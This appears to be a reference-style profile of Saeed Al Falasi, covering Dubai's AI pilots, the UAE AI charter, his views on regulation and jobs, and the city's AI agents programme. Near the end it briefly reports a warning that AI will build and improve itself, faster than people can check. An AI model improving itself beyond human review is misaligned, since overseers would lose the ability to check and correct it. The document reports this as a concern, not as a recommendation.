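| 10 November 2026 | Interview, Al Bayan | Dubai Future Week | Mostly paraphrase, in Arabic |

### Adoption that lasts

In the profile that Stackforce copied, Al Falasi describes his aim as "building capabilities that improve services and last", rather than projects that "make announcements and fade". He sees his task as turning what is technically possible into what institutions can absorb. A department can buy a capable AI system and still get little from it if its records are incomplete, its staff distrust the results or its procedures don't allow for them.

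That is a demanding standard, and the figures his centre publishes don't show whether it has met it. In the April 2025 release that TahawulTech carried, he said that Dubai had carried out its 75 pilots successfully. The centre's report on fifteen of them gave some striking results:

- The number of lost items recovered rose by 300%.
- Property valuations became 85% more accurate.
- AI systems could answer up to 80% of common customer enquiries automatically.
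- Operating costs fell by up to 70% in certain public services.

The last two figures are best cases, as "up to" implies. The first figure means that four times as many items were returned to their owners, but the release does not give the original number or say how long each system had been running. The number of services still in use two years later would be a better test of Al Falasi's aim than the number of pilots.

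In 2024, he told Zawya that Dubai would not adopt any technology "unless it impacts the quality of people in the city", presumably meaning their quality of life. He did not mention any technology that Dubai had rejected for this reason.

He gave an example of departments working together. In May 2023, he said, "we" launched a group to adopt generative AI in government services, and 33 entities soon joined. Bringing them together let each know what the others were doing. DCAI didn't open until June 2023, so he may have meant earlier work at the Foundation or got the date wrong by a month.

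### Ethics and data

Al Falasi's fullest remarks on ethics are also in the Zawya interview. The article is undated, but the interview can be dated to 11 June 2024. According to the article, it took place on a Tuesday at the AI Retreat, the day after the UAE cabinet announced an ethical charter for AI. The cabinet met on Monday, 10 June, according to Dubai Protocol's *Chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, UAE Cabinet reviews achievements* (2024), and Dubai Media Office reported the end of the Retreat on 11 June.

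He said that Dubai would abide by the charter and work with it. The charter has twelve principles, which CDO Magazine (2024) lists as starting with these six:

1. stronger ties between humans and machines
2. safety
3. algorithmic bias, where a system treats some groups of people unfairly
4. data privacy
5. transparency
6. human oversight, which keeps people able to check and correct what a system does

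The later principles in *The UAE Charter for the Development & Use of Artificial Intelligence* (UAE government, 2024) include access to the benefits of AI for everyone and respect for treaties and local laws. Under another, titled "Peaceful Coexistence with AI", technology should improve people's lives "without compromising human security or fundamental rights".

The charter is not legally binding. The law firm Latham & Watkins calls it "non-binding", and a guide from another firm, CMS's *AI laws and regulation in United Arab Emirates*, lists it with guidance and policies. The charter applies to all sectors that develop or adopt AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted AI Office Charter for Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, but this only defines its audience. Its principle on treaties and laws refers to binding rules that already applied.

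Al Falasi's promise was therefore voluntary. He made it seven weeks before the federal AI office adopted the charter on 30 July.

In the interview, he singled out data governance rather than going through the principles. Data governance covers who may collect, share and use data, and who is responsible for its quality. He called it a key concern and a building block for adopting AI, so for him it is a practical matter as much as an ethical one. A system that predicts what residents need, for example, may have to combine records from several departments, which must first agree on how to share them. The plan was still at an early stage. He said the team was consolidating its notes from the Retreat to understand "what the actual plan for Dubai would be".

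### Regulation

Al Falasi also told Zawya that nobody will abide by a framework unless it becomes law. This is his most pointed remark on regulation, although the wording is the reporter's paraphrase. The quote that follows it is about data, so he was probably arguing for binding rules on data rather than a general AI law. Still, the remark is hard to reconcile with his promise to follow a charter that isn't law. He said Dubai was heading towards such a law and that people could expect "something very soon", but he gave no date.

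His statements in press releases are milder. In June 2023 he told Dubai Media Office that the centre's taskforces would explore "flexible and appropriate regulatory frameworks" for AI in government. In the April 2025 release, he said the centre was building a platform to "shape enabling policies and legislation", among other things. "Enabling" suggests rules that make AI easier to adopt. He doesn't say in either release that the government should forbid any particular use of AI.

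Some of the announcements he promised followed. The Dubai Future Foundation and Digital Dubai, the emirate's digital government authority, launched a report on the state of AI in Dubai together with an AI policy, according to a release on Zawya. By Al Falasi's own argument, though, the policy would need to become law before people followed it. It is unclear whether Dubai has since passed the kind of law he had in mind.

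His views on this subject may have some influence, because CMS lists DCAI among four bodies and officials that share oversight of AI in the UAE. The other three, which are federal or based in Abu Dhabi, are the minister for AI, a council for AI and blockchain, and a council for AI and advanced technology.

### The UAE's national strategy

Al Ittihad published a short interview with Al Falasi on 3 June 2026, under a headline about the UAE strengthening its global lead in AI. According to the newspaper's summary, he attributed that lead to an early and ambitious vision and said a national strategy had then turned opportunities into projects and laid the basis for an advanced AI sector.

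The UAE did start early; Sheikh Mohammed announced its AI strategy in October 2017, more than five years before DCAI opened. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *His Highness Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid launches UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2017) called the strategy the first of its kind in the world, although Canada had announced a national AI strategy in March 2017.

It is harder to show that the strategy caused the country's current position. Public money and partnerships with foreign technology companies may have mattered as much, and some of that investment might have happened without a strategy. The summary also includes no ranking or other measure of the UAE's lead. CDO Magazine describes the strategy's goal as making the UAE a leading AI nation by 2031, so leading the world in 2026 would put the country well ahead of schedule. UAE officials commonly credit the country's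 leadership with its successes, so this statement probably reveals less about Al Falasi's own thinking than his remarks on data do.

### People and work

In November 2026 Al Falasi told Al Bayan that technology is a means of improving people's lives and widening their opportunities, not an end in itself. He described AI, robots and advanced computing as tools that enable people and make them more productive rather than replace them. The newspaper paraphrased his remarks, which were about the outlook of Dubai Future Week, whose slogan was "For the human of the future". They are closer to a statement of the event's theme than to a forecast about jobs.

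Whether AI replaces people depends partly on whether you count tasks or jobs. It is already taking over tasks in Dubai's government. According to TahawulTech, the chatbots described in the 2025 report from Al Falasi's centre can answer up to 60% of routine enquiries in different government entities. Staff presumably handled many of those enquiries before.

Later in the month of his interview, Sheikh Hamdan approved a much larger programme of 93 AI agents, which are programs that can carry out tasks with little supervision (Saseendran, 2026, *Dubai launches "City AI Agent" to understand residents' needs and revolutionise services*). The government expects them to free up 812,000 working hours and save 151 million dirhams (about $41 million). If the hours are a yearly total, they equal the work of roughly 400 full-time employees.

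The expected saving is about 186 dirhams ($51) per hour, which could just be the value of the employees' time. In that case the government may keep the same staff and give them other work, as Al Falasi's description implies. The government would save cash on wages only by employing fewer people, hiring more slowly or paying for less overtime and outside help. The announcement is therefore consistent with his claim but doesn't prove it.

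Other officials have been less reassuring. Omar Sultan Al Olama, the federal AI minister, told the Dubai AI Festival in October 2026 that there would be disruption to the public and private sectors, according to Abigael. Disruption can mean new ways of working as well as job losses, so he was not necessarily contradicting Al Falasi. MBRSG, a school of government in Dubai, has studied how likely AI is to automate or assist with the tasks of the emirate's government employees. It treated automation as a real possibility and looked at which employees were most exposed.

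### Advanced AI

By endorsing the UAE charter, Al Falasi supported its principles on safety and human oversight, at least in general terms. But he does not discuss the risks of advanced AI, including people losing control of it, in the Zawya or Al Bayan interview, the releases of June 2023 and April 2025, or his profile. Nor does he mention regulating the most powerful models or alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. He may have discussed these subjects at conferences or in interviews that are harder to find, and his silence in these sources does not show whether he thinks the risks are large or small.

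His chief executive, Khalfan Belhoul, has raised one of these subjects, warning officials at the AI Retreat on 18 November 2026 that AI will start building and improving itself, according to Pereira. Researchers worry about this because systems that help create their successors could advance faster than people can check them. Pereira paraphrased the warning in one sentence, so it is not clear how soon Belhoul expects this or how dangerous he thinks it would be.

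It was a small part of a speech titled "From Access to Advantage", whose theme Emarat Al Youm described as the move from making AI available to getting practical value from it. Belhoul also asked whom people can trust "once anything can be generated", which is a more immediate problem for a government that has to verify documents and identities.

Belhoul said Dubai accepts that mistakes will happen. He pointed to regulatory sandboxes, which let officials test new technology quickly under special rules that protect the public. Sandboxes work well for products whose faults appear during a trial, but they would probably do little about AI that improves itself inside the companies developing it, most of which are outside Dubai.
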